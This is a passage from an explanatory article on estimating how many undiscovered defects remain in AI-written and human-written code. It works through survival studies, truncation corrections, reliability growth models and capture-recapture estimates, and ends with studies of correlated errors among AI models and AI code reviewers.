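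The paper's validation suggests the true survival rate could be higher. Two researchers checked 99 issues by hand. The accuracy figures Liu and colleagues report for this check are consistent only if 48 of those issues were still present, about twice the headline rate. The sample came from hand-verified commits, so it may give more weight to commits with few issues than the full count does.

Neither figure measures the share of latent defects that remain. Anyone can list these issues by running the same tools, but the tools would probably not flag the leap-day function. An issue can also disappear because somebody deleted the file, even if nobody had noticed the issue.

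Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until someone changed or deleted each line, or until the end of 2025. When they compared AI-written and human-written lines within the same project, the hazard ratio was 0.83. This means that, at any given time, a surviving AI-written line was about 17% less likely to be changed or deleted than a surviving human-written one.

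This result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. When every line counts equally, a few very large pull requests dominate, and the ratio becomes 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.20. The timing is also odd, because AI-written and human lines changed at the same rate in the first two weeks after merging and differed only later. After three months the ratio was 0.65.

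Developers change lines to fix bugs, but also to add features, tidy up or keep pace with other software, and a defective line can stay untouched for years because nobody has found the defect. Rahman and colleagues therefore classified the commits that changed the lines. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed AI-written code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a difference small enough to be noise. Multiplying the hazard ratio by the ratio of these shares gives 0.83 × 35.6/32.5 ≈ 0.91. This figure is rough because it mixes lines with commits, but it suggests that bug fixes change AI-written code about as often as human code. Most of the AI-written lines came from Copilot, Codex and Devin in the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer agents.

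### Correcting for defects that nobody has found yet

Rahman and colleagues could include lines that nobody had changed yet because they knew those lines existed. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. Latent defects are a worse problem because they don't appear in the data at all. A list of defects found so far in six-month-old code contains only those that took less than six months to find, a bias called right truncation.

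Insurers deal with the same problem every year. Some accidents have already happened, but the claims haven't arrived, and the insurer needs to set money aside for them. Insurers call these claims "incurred but not reported". They look at older years, for which nearly all the claims are in, and work out what share had typically arrived by a given point. Dividing the claims received so far by that share gives an estimate of the eventual total. The software blogger fffej points out that latent bugs are in the same position as unreported claims. The correction for defects is:

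estimated total = defects found so far ÷ share of defects that surface by this age

Suppose a team has found 100 defects in code that it merged six months ago. If every defect has the same constant chance of discovery per month, and discovery takes *m* months on average, the share that surfaces within six months is 1 − e^(−6/m).

- With a mean delay of 30 months, the share is 18%. The 100 known defects imply about 550 in total, of which 450 are still latent.
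- With a mean delay of 10 months, the share is 45%. The total is about 220, and 120 are still latent.

If the team merged the code evenly over the six months instead of all at once, much of it is even younger, and the totals rise to about 1,070 and 400.

The estimate depends heavily on the mean delay, which the team can't learn from the young code. Among defects found within six months, the average delay would be 2.9 months if the true mean is 30 months and 2.7 months if it is 10, a difference of about six days. With only 100 defects, the average varies randomly by about five days, so the data can barely distinguish 450 latent defects from 120.

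Truncation also distorts comparisons with older code. Suppose human code that is five years old and AI-written code that is six months old started with the same number of defects per line, and defects take an average of 30 months to find. People will have found about 86% of the defects in the human code and 18% of those in the AI-written code, so the human code will appear to have almost five times as many defects per line.

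The distribution of delays matters as well as the mean. If half the defects are easy to find, with a mean delay of 2 months, and half are hard, with a mean delay of 58 months, the overall mean is still 30 months. But 52% of the defects surface within six months, so 100 known defects imply a total of only about 190. Nearly all the remaining defects are hard to find. This is why insurers use the whole reporting pattern from past years rather than just an average. A software team can do the same if it recorded when it merged and discovered each defect in its older code.

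### How long vulnerabilities stay hidden

Published measurements of these delays mostly concern vulnerabilities in human-written code. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) distinguishes how long a vulnerability is in the code before someone notices it from how long attackers can exploit it, which runs from the release of the vulnerable version until users install the patch. Forecasting latent defects requires the time before discovery.

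Estimates of how long vulnerabilities persist vary widely. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a study by Bandara and colleagues, who found that vulnerabilities in open-source JavaScript projects lasted 511 days on average, or about 17 months. GitHub's security report, *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), gives about four years before detection. GitHub warns that this is probably an overestimate, because advisories often list every version before the fix as affected, even versions released before the flaw was introduced. The report also cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that zero-days, vulnerabilities known only to hackers who can exploit them, typically go undetected for five years.

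The table applies each of these delays to the 100 defects found after six months, treating the four- and five-year figures as means.

| Mean delay | Basis | Share found within six months | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Assumed | 45% | 220 |
| 17 months | JavaScript vulnerabilities | 30% | 330 |
| 30 months | Assumed | 18% | 550 |
| 4 years | *2020 State of the Octoverse* | 12% | 850 |
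| 5 years | RAND, zero-days | 10% | 1,050 |

Ordinary defects probably surface sooner than vulnerabilities, because users run into them by accident, so the lower rows are a poor guide to defects in general. Researchers can only measure the lifetimes of vulnerabilities that have been found, so right truncation makes these averages too short as well. Repairs also complicate the counts, because in 90% of the projects that Bandara and colleagues studied, commits that fixed vulnerabilities also introduced new ones.

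The delays in finding bugs in human code may not apply to AI-written code. fffej argues that if AI increases the amount of code faster than people's use of it, each piece will get less real-world exposure and its bugs will take longer to surface. Early comparisons that find similar bug rates would then be misleading. Zhao expects the same flaw to appear in many projects because millions of developers use the same few models. Anyone who finds the flaw once can scan thousands of repositories for copies, so discoveries would come in batches rather than at a constant rate.

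The corrections for missing traces and for young code multiply. If AI-written code entered open-source projects evenly over the 11 months that the Radar covers, and vulnerabilities took an average of 17 months to surface, about 27% would have surfaced by the end. Zhao's 400 to 700 cases would then imply 1,500 to 2,600 in total. With a mean delay of four years, only 11% would have surfaced, which implies 3,800 to 6,600. The volume of AI-written code grew quickly over the period, so most of it was younger than this assumes, and the same delays would imply higher totals.

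## What can reliability growth models say about the defects that remain?

Correcting for young code requires knowing how long defects typically go undiscovered, and the delays used so far came from other software or from assumptions. Reliability growth models are meant to estimate this delay from the program's own history. As a team finds and fixes defects, fewer remain, so new ones should turn up more slowly. A growth model fits a curve to this slowdown and extends it.

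### Three curves

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest growth models in 1972. Suppose a program starts with *N* defects, and each has the same constant chance φ of causing a failure in the next hour of testing. The team fixes each defect as soon as it causes a failure. Once *i* − 1 defects are gone, the rate at which the next failure arrives is:

rate = φ × (N − (i − 1))

With 120 defects and a φ of 1% per hour, the first failure takes 50 minutes on average. When 30 defects are left, the average wait for the next failure is 3 hours 20 minutes, and when one is left, it is 100 hours. The model estimates *N* and φ from how the waits lengthen.

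Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 replaces these steps with a smooth curve. Let *m* be the expected number of discoveries by time *t*, *a* the expected total, and *b* the discovery rate for each defect. New discoveries then arrive at the rate *b* × (*a* − *m*). The number of undiscovered defects shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, so *a*e^(−bt) are left at time *t*, and the expected number of discoveries is:

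m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Pai (2013) points out in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* that the two models are mathematically equivalent. The main difference is that *N* is a definite number of defects, whereas *a* is an average. The formula is also another form of the insurers' correction described earlier, because 1 − e^(−bt) is the share of defects that surface by time *t*, and *b* is one divided by the mean delay.

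Musa and Okumoto (1984) gave up the finite total. In their model, each discovery lowers the discovery rate by a fixed percentage, so the rate is λ₀e^(−θm), where λ₀ is the rate at the start and θ sets how fast it falls. Solving for *m* gives:

m(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt)

One justification for a logarithmic model is that testers find the easily triggered defects first, so early repairs reduce the failure rate more than later ones. The logarithm grows ever more slowly but never levels off, so the model implies infinitely many defects. No real program has that many, but Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, argues that the assumption may be close enough to the truth, since teams rewrite code before they have found every defect in it.

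| Model | Defects | Testing effort | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | A fixed number, all equally easy to find | The same in every unit of time | Immediate, and never adds a defect |
| Goel–Okumoto | A random number averaging *a*, all equally easy to find | The same in every unit of time | Immediate, and never adds a defect |
| Musa–Okumoto | No finite number; later ones are harder to find | The same in every unit of time | Immediate, and lowers the failure rate by a fixed percentage |

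### Same history, different totals

Suppose testers find 60 defects in the first month and 30 in the second, with equal effort. In the Goel–Okumoto model, each month's discoveries are a fixed fraction of the previous month's, here one half. The following months should bring 15, 7.5, 3.75 and so on, which adds up to 30. The estimated total is therefore 120, of which 30 remain. For any two equal periods with *D*₁ and *D*₂ discoveries, the calculation reduces to:

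estimated total = D₁² ÷ (D₁ − D₂)

The estimate is sensitive to the monthly counts because it divides by the difference between them. If the second month had produced 45 discoveries instead of 30, the estimated total would double to 240, and the number remaining would rise from 30 to 135. If it had produced 60, there would be no finite estimate. Even if the second month's true average is 30, random variation will often produce anywhere from 25 to 35 discoveries, and the estimated number remaining will range from 18 to 49.

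The Musa–Okumoto curve also exactly fits the 60 discoveries in the first month and 30 in the second, with each discovery lowering the discovery rate by about 1.6%. It predicts about 20 discoveries in the third month, compared with 15 under Goel–Okumoto, and a total of about 177 by the end of the tenth month.

Much larger totals also fit the same monthly counts. Suppose the program started with 53 easy defects, each with a 75% chance of discovery per month, and 1,025 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. Testers would again expect to find about 60 in the first month and 30 in the second, but about 990 defects would remain after that.

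| | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto | Easy and hard defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 and 2 | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 60, 30 |
| Month 3 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Found by month 10 | 120 | 177 | 240 |
| Total | 120 | No limit | 1,078 |

A third month with 18 discoveries would be consistent with all three predictions. They differ clearly only over several more months, and even then the data provide little information about defects that are too hard to find in that time.

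### Four releases at Tandem

Wood worked at Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed them to run continuously. He fitted growth models to the defects found during final testing of parts of four software releases, then compared the models' predictions with the defects found in the first year after release. To keep the real counts confidential, he scaled them so that the number of defects testers found in Release 1 became 100.

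| Release | Found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four Goel–Okumoto predictions are very close. For Release 1, the shortcut from the two-month example gives almost the same answer as Wood's full fit. Testers found about 66 defects in the first half of the test hours and 34 in the second, which implies a total of 136. The full fit gave 133, and 134 had been found by the end of the first year.

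The miss on Release 2 is hard to interpret because very few customers used that release. The other 56 predicted defects may never have existed, or nobody may have triggered them. Release 3 was very similar, with some added features, and Wood got a better result by treating the two as one release that gained new code partway through testing. He writes that he made such adjustments during testing, not in hindsight, but also that he examined Release 2 because its prediction had been far too high. He concedes that no single method handled all four releases.

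The estimates depended heavily on the choice of curve. When Wood fitted nine models to all 20 weeks of data from Release 1, their estimates of the remaining defects ranged from 2 to 362. The lowest came from a model that assumes testing starts slowly, which didn't match the data. The highest came from the Pareto model, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, as in the example with easy and hard defects. That is more realistic than Goel–Okumoto's assumption, but the Pareto model's prediction was about ten times too high for the first year.

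We don't know whether the estimate was also too high for the true number of latent defects, because a year of customer use reveals only the defects that customers run into. Wood checked some releases for later discoveries and found that they roughly offset first-year reports that turned out not to be new defects. Still, his results are stronger evidence that the models can forecast discoveries than that they can count all the remaining defects. The results also cover only the two most serious of Tandem's four severity levels.

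### Measuring time by effort

Until 1975, growth models measured time by the calendar. Musa then proposed counting execution time, the hours a processor spends running the program, because a week without testing gives no information about how many defects are left. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, reports substantial evidence that execution time works better.

Tandem's Release 4 shows how much the choice between calendar time and execution time can affect the estimate. With calendar time, Wood's curve fit failed until week 15, when it estimated a total of 457 defects. The estimate then fell every week, to 85 in week 19. With execution time, the estimate stayed between 44 and 53 from week 11 onwards. Testing and the first year of use together revealed 51 defects.

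Measuring execution time still requires judgement. Other groups at Tandem were reporting many of the defects in Release 4, so Wood added their test hours to those of the team responsible for the release. Where nobody records execution time, Lyu suggests substitutes such as staff hours, transactions or the number of tests run. Counting tests worked badly at Tandem because testers ran many short, simple tests early on. For Release 3, the estimated total was 132 defects using the number of tests and 84 using execution time, compared with 81 actually found.

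### Later verdicts

The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of reliability methods for defence systems, concludes that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the future reliability of software in development. Its main reason is that repairs sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability doesn't improve steadily. It also objects that the same software has different failure rates when people use it differently, and that many teams keep working until every automated test passes, which can leave no failures to fit a curve to. The council prefers models based on measurable features of the code and its history, such as how complex a file is and how often people change it.

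Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) reviews the research literature and reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that the Jelinski–Moranda model doesn't match the available datasets, and that researchers in the 1970s typically proposed a new model and checked it against one small dataset. Much of the data also comes from testing, where managers care more about finding as many faults as possible than about imitating how customers use the software. A curve fitted to such data may be a poor guide to the failures that customers will experience.

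Vulnerabilities are a harder test for growth models, because people at many organisations search for them and nobody records their hours. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If the rate doesn't fall, a growth model can't estimate how many are left.

Ozment and Schechter responded in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They traced each vulnerability through the code's history to find when it first appeared, then studied the 87 that were present in a 1998 release and were reported over the next 7.5 years. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow decline. Half of these vulnerabilities took more than two and a half years to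 be found.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests of fit and predictive accuracy. They used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the vulnerabilities in the original release, which implies about 42 still to find. But a logarithmic model has no finite total, so it can't by itself give a percentage found. Its rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start of the study to 0.024 at the end. On those figures, the model predicts 42 more discoveries in about six years, and further discoveries after that.

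The falling rate could also reflect less searching. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for the number or skill of the people looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, two other open-source projects, the number of people committing vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This is a reason to take the explanation seriously, but it doesn't show whether more defects brought in more fixers or more fixers found more defects.

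*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every release, but newly written code was not consistently safer. This is only modest support for the 2006 result. Shi and colleagues note that the counts for recent releases may be incomplete, so the latest part of the decline may look steeper than it is.

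### The case for short forecasts

Defenders of growth models can reply that short-range forecasts are useful even if they don't reach the final total. A team deciding whether to test for another week wants to know how many defects that week will reveal, and it can check the forecast a week later. Wood refitted his curves every week and suggested trusting a prediction only once the estimated total changed by no more than about 10% from week to week. This usually happened about 60% of the way through testing, when the curve had visibly begun to bend. Earlier estimates could be absurd. In week 7 of Release 3, the model gave a total of 5,000 defects when Wood entered test hours, and 400 when he entered the same hours as a percentage of the plan.

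A team can also correct a model that is consistently wrong. Suppose the model has repeatedly given a 50% chance that the next defect would appear within ten hours of testing, and it did in 28 of 40 cases. The model has been too optimistic, so the team can treat its future 50% forecasts as 70%. In a related check, Ozment and Schechter compared each wait between vulnerabilities with the model's prediction from the data up to that point, and rejected models whose errors were too large or too one-sided.

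*Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, by Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), gives an idea of typical accuracy over a longer range. They fitted six classical curves to the first half of each of 60 defect histories and used the best-fitting curve to predict the second half. The median error was 15.5% of the cumulative count. Because that count includes the defects from the first half, the error is a larger share of the defects still to be found. In Tandem's Release 1, which had 66 discoveries by the halfway point and 100 by the end, an error of 15.5 defects at the end would be almost half of the 34 discoveries still to come.

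Checking and recalibrating helps only with predictions whose outcomes are soon known. In the two-month example, a team could learn within a few months whether to expect 15 or 20 discoveries in a month, but it might never learn whether 30 or 990 defects remained. Lyu also requires that testing and use not change radically, which is difficult when a team adopts AI coding agents.

### What AI coding does to the assumptions

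The models assume that only repairs change the code, which was never quite true. Wood reports that Tandem's programmers frequently added new code throughout testing, but a team using AI agents may merge far more of it. In the program with 120 defects, testers find half of the remaining defects each month, so they find 60 in the first month. Suppose a merge adds 20 defects at the start of the second month. Testers then find 40 that month, and 40 remain. Fitted to 60 discoveries followed by 40, the Goel–Okumoto model estimates that the program had 180 defects in total and that 80 remain, twice the true number. If the merge adds 60 defects instead, testers find 60 in both months and the model gives no finite estimate, although only 60 defects remain.

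A drop in testing effort causes the opposite error. If nobody adds code but the team does half as much testing in the second month, it will find about 18 defects. The model will then estimate that 7 remain, when 42 actually do. Measuring effort corrects for this, but AI makes effort harder to measure. An hour of fuzzing, an hour of human review and an hour of review by an AI agent are not equivalent, and a stronger model may find more in an hour than the one it replaced. A sudden increase in search effort raises the estimate.

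Imperfect repair does less damage than the National Research Council's criticism suggests, provided its rate is steady. A variant of Jelinski–Moranda in Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, allows for it with the following formula:

rate = φ × (N − p(i − 1))

Tian's slides describe *p* as the probability of imperfect debugging, but it must be the probability that a repair works, since *p* = 1 gives the original model. Suppose *p* is 80%, in line with the roughly 20% of test-passing AI patches that failed the stricter SWE-ABS tests. A discovery history of 60 and 30 still produces the same curve and a total of 120, but that total now counts repairs, including repeat attempts. The program therefore started with 96 defects (80% of 120), and after 90 repairs it has 24 left instead of 30. *p* can't be estimated from the discovery data, so it has to be measured separately.

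Repairs that create hard-to-find defects are a bigger problem. Wood observed that testers were less likely to find defects introduced by a repair, because they usually retested the repaired code less thoroughly than they had tested the original. If AI agents write more of the repairs and check them only against existing tests, more of the remaining defects may be ones those tests can't find.

The hardest assumption to justify may be that the defects come from one stable source. A code base in 2026 may contain work by people and by several generations of AI models, each with its own typical mistakes. For instance, the human and AI versions of the Linux utilities failed in different ways when Shafique and colleagues tested them. Each kind of defect may have its own discovery rate, and a single curve can then badly underestimate the number of hard-to-find defects, as in the example with 990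 left. The models also assume that failures are independent, which would not hold if flaws in AI-written code are discovered in batches, as the founder of the Vibe Security Radar expects.

AI agents may also remove the part of the defect history that the models need. A recommended practice from IEEE (2008) quotes a saying that "software learns to pass its tests". An agent that revises its code until the tests pass has fixed the easy defects before it submits anything, and probably nobody logs them. Similarly, human developers at Tandem usually didn't report defects in their own products before handing the products to the test team. The curve then starts with the harder defects, whose discovery rate may fall too slowly for a team to see any bend.

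### Adapting the models

Wood's method for Releases 2 and 3 deals directly with changing code. It came from a 1987 book by Musa and colleagues, and works in three steps:

1. Fit one Goel–Okumoto curve to the discoveries before the new code arrived and another to those after it.
2. Use the second curve to work out when testers would have made each discovery if all the code had been there from the start.
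3. Fit a single curve to the adjusted times.

For the combined release, this gave a total of 214 defects, of which testers had found 181. The method suits one large addition of code. A team that merges code every hour would need a new stage for each merge, and few stages would contain enough discoveries to fit a curve.

A simpler approach is to divide the number of defects found by the amount of code. One project described in the IEEE document was writing and testing its software at the same time, so its engineers counted problems per 100,000 lines each month. This keeps a growing program from looking worse merely because it is larger. It doesn't correct for right truncation, so a lot of recent code could make the program look better than it is.

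Other variants add a curve for testing effort, allow the discovery rate to jump at a certain date, or let repairs introduce defects. These changes make the assumptions more realistic, but each adds quantities that the team must estimate from the same short history. At Tandem, the simple exponential curve predicted better than the more complex ones.

To address the shortage of data, Kim and colleagues generated artificial defect histories from four classical growth models, picked out those that resembled the project being studied, and trained a neural network on them to predict the project's later discoveries. The median error fell from 15.5% to 11.9%. On individual projects, the new method beat the best-fitting classical curve in 38 cases, lost in 21 and tied in one. However, all four classical models level off at a finite total, so the network learned only from histories in which discoveries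 eventually run out, and its predictions can't show whether they do in a real project.

The real histories used for testing also have limits. Three of the 60 are Tandem releases that Wood published in 1996. Kim and colleagues warn that many public datasets are old and small, and that it is hard to tell how many defects remained undetected when data collection ended. Therefore, even a perfect prediction of the second half of these histories would not confirm how many latent defects remained.

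No published study appears to have fitted a growth model to AI-written code. Shafique and colleagues did not fit a curve to the failures their fuzz tests exposed. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), which analysed five AI models' solutions to 4,442 Java tasks, lists tracking such software over time as future work. Google already logs which parts of its code AI wrote. To fit a growth model to those parts, it would also need to know which change introduced each defect, when somebody found it, and how much testing or use the code had received by then.

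## Can overlap between reviewers reveal what all of them missed?

Growth models need a dated history of discoveries, which teams rarely have for AI-written code, but capture-recapture needs only two or more reviews of the same code. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. They trap some animals, mark them, release them, and trap again. If most of the second catch is already marked, the first catch probably included most of the population. In software, each review corresponds to a round of trapping, and a defect found in two reviews corresponds to a recaptured animal.

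### The two-reviewer estimate

Suppose Ana and Ben review the same code separately. Ana finds 30 defects, Ben finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30 defects, or 60%. If he also found 60% of all the defects, his 24 are 60% of the total, and the total is 40. For reviewers who find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects, with *m* in common, the estimate is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

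Ana and Ben found 36 different defects between them, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found. Multiplying the 12 defects only Ana found by the 6 only Ben found, then dividing by the 18 they both found, gives the same estimate.

This formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, allows the reviewers to differ in skill, as they do here, where Ana finds 75% of the defects and Ben 60%. It requires the code to stay the same between reviews, which is easy to arrange. It also requires the team to tell real defects from false alarms and to recognise when two reports describe the same defect. If each list also contained ten false alarms that the other lacked, the estimate would rise from 40 to about 76.

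The hardest requirement to meet is that a defect Ana found is no easier for Ben to find than one she missed. Suppose a program has 50 easy defects, which any reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, with a 10% chance. Two reviewers will each find about 50 defects, with 41 in common, so the formula gives a total of 61. Together they have found 59, which leaves an estimated 2, but 41 actually remain. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy defects, so it mostly shows how thoroughly the reviewers found those.

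### More reviewers

With more than two reviewers, the defects that only one or two of them found give some information about the defects that are hard to find. Two common estimators use this information. In both, *D* is the number of different defects found, *k* is the number of reviewers, *f*₁ is the number of defects that exactly one reviewer found, and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two found.

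- Jackknife (in its simplest form): N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) ÷ k
- Chao: N = D + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In the program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects, four reviewers would find about 67 defects, 14.8 of them once and 4.9 twice. The jackknife gives a total of 78 and Chao's estimator gives 90. Both are much closer than 61 to the true total of 100, but they imply that the reviewers missed 11 and 22 defects, when they really missed 33.

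### Defects that neither reviewer can see

Suppose the code that Ana and Ben reviewed also contained 40 defects of a kind that neither can see, perhaps because neither ever thinks about leap days. Their lists would still contain 30 and 24 defects with 18 in common, and the estimate would still be 40. But the true total would be 80, and they would have missed 44 defects instead of 4. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would not help, nor would the jackknife or Chao's estimator, because these defects never enter the counts.

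Most shared blind spots are only partial. A single number, the odds ratio θ, can describe how strongly two reviewers' findings go together:

missed by both = θ × (found only by Ana × found only by Ben) ÷ found by both

If the reviews are independent, θ is 1 and the formula gives the original estimate of 4 missed defects. If Ben tends to find the same defects as Ana, θ is above 1, and with the 40 invisible defects it is 11. Reviewers who specialise can push θ below 1. If Ana looked mainly for security problems and Ben mainly for slow code, they might have only 2 defects in common, and the two-reviewer formula would estimate a total of 360 defects.

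The two lists can't reveal θ. They give three numbers (defects found only by Ana, only by Ben, and by both), but there are four unknowns: the total, each reviewer's detection rate, and θ. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) describes a 1997 model by Ebrahimi that allows for reviewers who collaborate or specialise. Such models need an assumption in place of the missing number. With more reviewers, a model can estimate the dependence between pairs, but it must still assume something about the defects that everyone missed, because there are no data on those.

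### Inspections with a known answer

Briand and colleagues tested the estimators on data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Six to eight software professionals separately inspected each of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers then formed every possible group of two to six inspectors and compared the estimates from each group with the known total.

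| Model | Reviewers' skill | Defects' difficulty | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Equal | Equal | −36% | −28% |
| Mt | Varies | Equal | −45% | −34% |
| Mh (jackknife) | Equal | Varies | −52% | −28% |

Mt is essentially the two-reviewer formula extended to larger groups. With two reviewers, its median error was −45%, so it would typically estimate 16 defects in a document that has 29. The jackknife did worst with two reviewers, although its assumption about difficulty is more realistic. One reason is that its estimate with two reviewers can't exceed one and a half times the number of defects found, so it is always too low when they find less than two thirds of the defects.

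Chao's estimators had smaller median errors but were occasionally far off. The worst estimate from any group of three inspectors was 15 times the true total. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and recommended the jackknife for four or more.

They also tried to correct for the bias by dividing each estimate by 0.55, because estimates were typically 45% too low. This magnified the random differences between estimates, roughly tripling their variance. The correction also failed for individual documents. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been roughly right became too high.

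The estimation errors may be larger than the table shows, because the "true" totals for the NASA documents include only defects that people found in later stages of development. The inspectors were also reading requirements written in English, so the results may not carry over to code.

### Which estimator is best?

El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) were more favourable about small teams in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*. They simulated code inspections and found that the best estimator for two inspectors was one that allows them to differ in skill. It always produced an estimate, and it led to better decisions about whether to reinspect the code than a policy of never reinspecting.

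This doesn't really contradict the NASA results. El Emam and Laitenberger found that the estimator works well when its assumptions hold, and the NASA data suggest that they often don't. A rough estimate can also be good enough for a yes-or-no decision, but a policy of never inspecting again is easy to beat, and shared blind spots bias the decision towards stopping too early. Suppose a team inspects code again whenever reviewers have found less than 80% of the estimated defects. Ana and Ben have found 36 of an estimated 40, or 90%, so the code passes. If the 40 invisible defects exist, they have found only 36 of 80, or 45%, and the code should be inspected again.

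Other studies also disagree about the estimators. According to Briand and colleagues, a 1993 simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta found that the jackknife greatly overestimated the total and that the unequal-skill model was better. In 1998, Runeson and Wohlin found that the unequal-skill model overestimated the number of defects in C programs, probably because the inspectors had already found nearly all of them. Most evaluations in the method's first decade in software inspections recommended the jackknife, but there were few reports from everyday use. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors, far more than earlier studies, and found that estimators based on sample coverage did better. These first estimate how much of the defect population the reviewers have covered, then calculate the total from that.

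The best estimator therefore seems to depend on how many reviewers there are, how much they find, and how much the defects vary in difficulty. A team can't observe that variation directly. Briand and colleagues also cite a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. Unlike a guess, a statistical estimate has a calculation that someone else can check, but the statistical methods haven't clearly beaten the inspectors' own judgement.

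Counting faulty components may be easier than counting individual defects. Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating the number of components with defects post-release...*, adapted capture-recapture to do this and reported that it worked quite well in a case study. A team could use such an estimate to decide whether to release, though one faulty component may contain many defects.

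### Separate programs, same mistakes

A team that could never assign six people to review one change can easily run six AI models on it, but the models may all miss the same defects.

Software engineers met a similar problem in the 1980s. Designers of safety-critical systems hoped to have several teams write the same program independently, run all the versions at once, and use the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran each version on a million random inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that the programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Supporters of the approach disputed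 the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

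Most of these joint failures probably come from one mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will contain them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages. Combining programs still helped. Groups of three that voted failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Redundancy can therefore be worthwhile even when failures overlap, but overlap is a more serious problem for estimating how many defects remain.

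The pattern extends beyond one geometry problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance, and on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 72% did. Voting among five solutions achieved only 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, rather than because the models share blind spots, but both effects make the two-reviewer formula's estimate too low.

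Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because accurate models would then agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong.

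*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### AI reviewers on known bugs

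These studies concern mistakes in writing code or answering questions. Two experiments from October 2026 give more direct evidence, because they recorded which known defects each reviewer found and which both reviewers missed.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) uses 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged and missed the other half, which people found later. AI agents then reviewed the original changes without being told that the code contained bugs. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. If the agent and the human reviewers found bugs independently, these two percentages would be about the same.

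In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of AI-written work. Ten of the pieces were code, and the others were tutorials and presentation scripts. The table compares the two-reviewer formula's estimate of missed defects with the true number in each experiment.

| Reviewers | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated missed | Actually missed | θ |
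|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and Claude Opus 5 (Yang and colleagues) | 500 | 719 | 398 | 82 | 179 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 56 | 64 | 35 | 17 | 65 | 3.7 |

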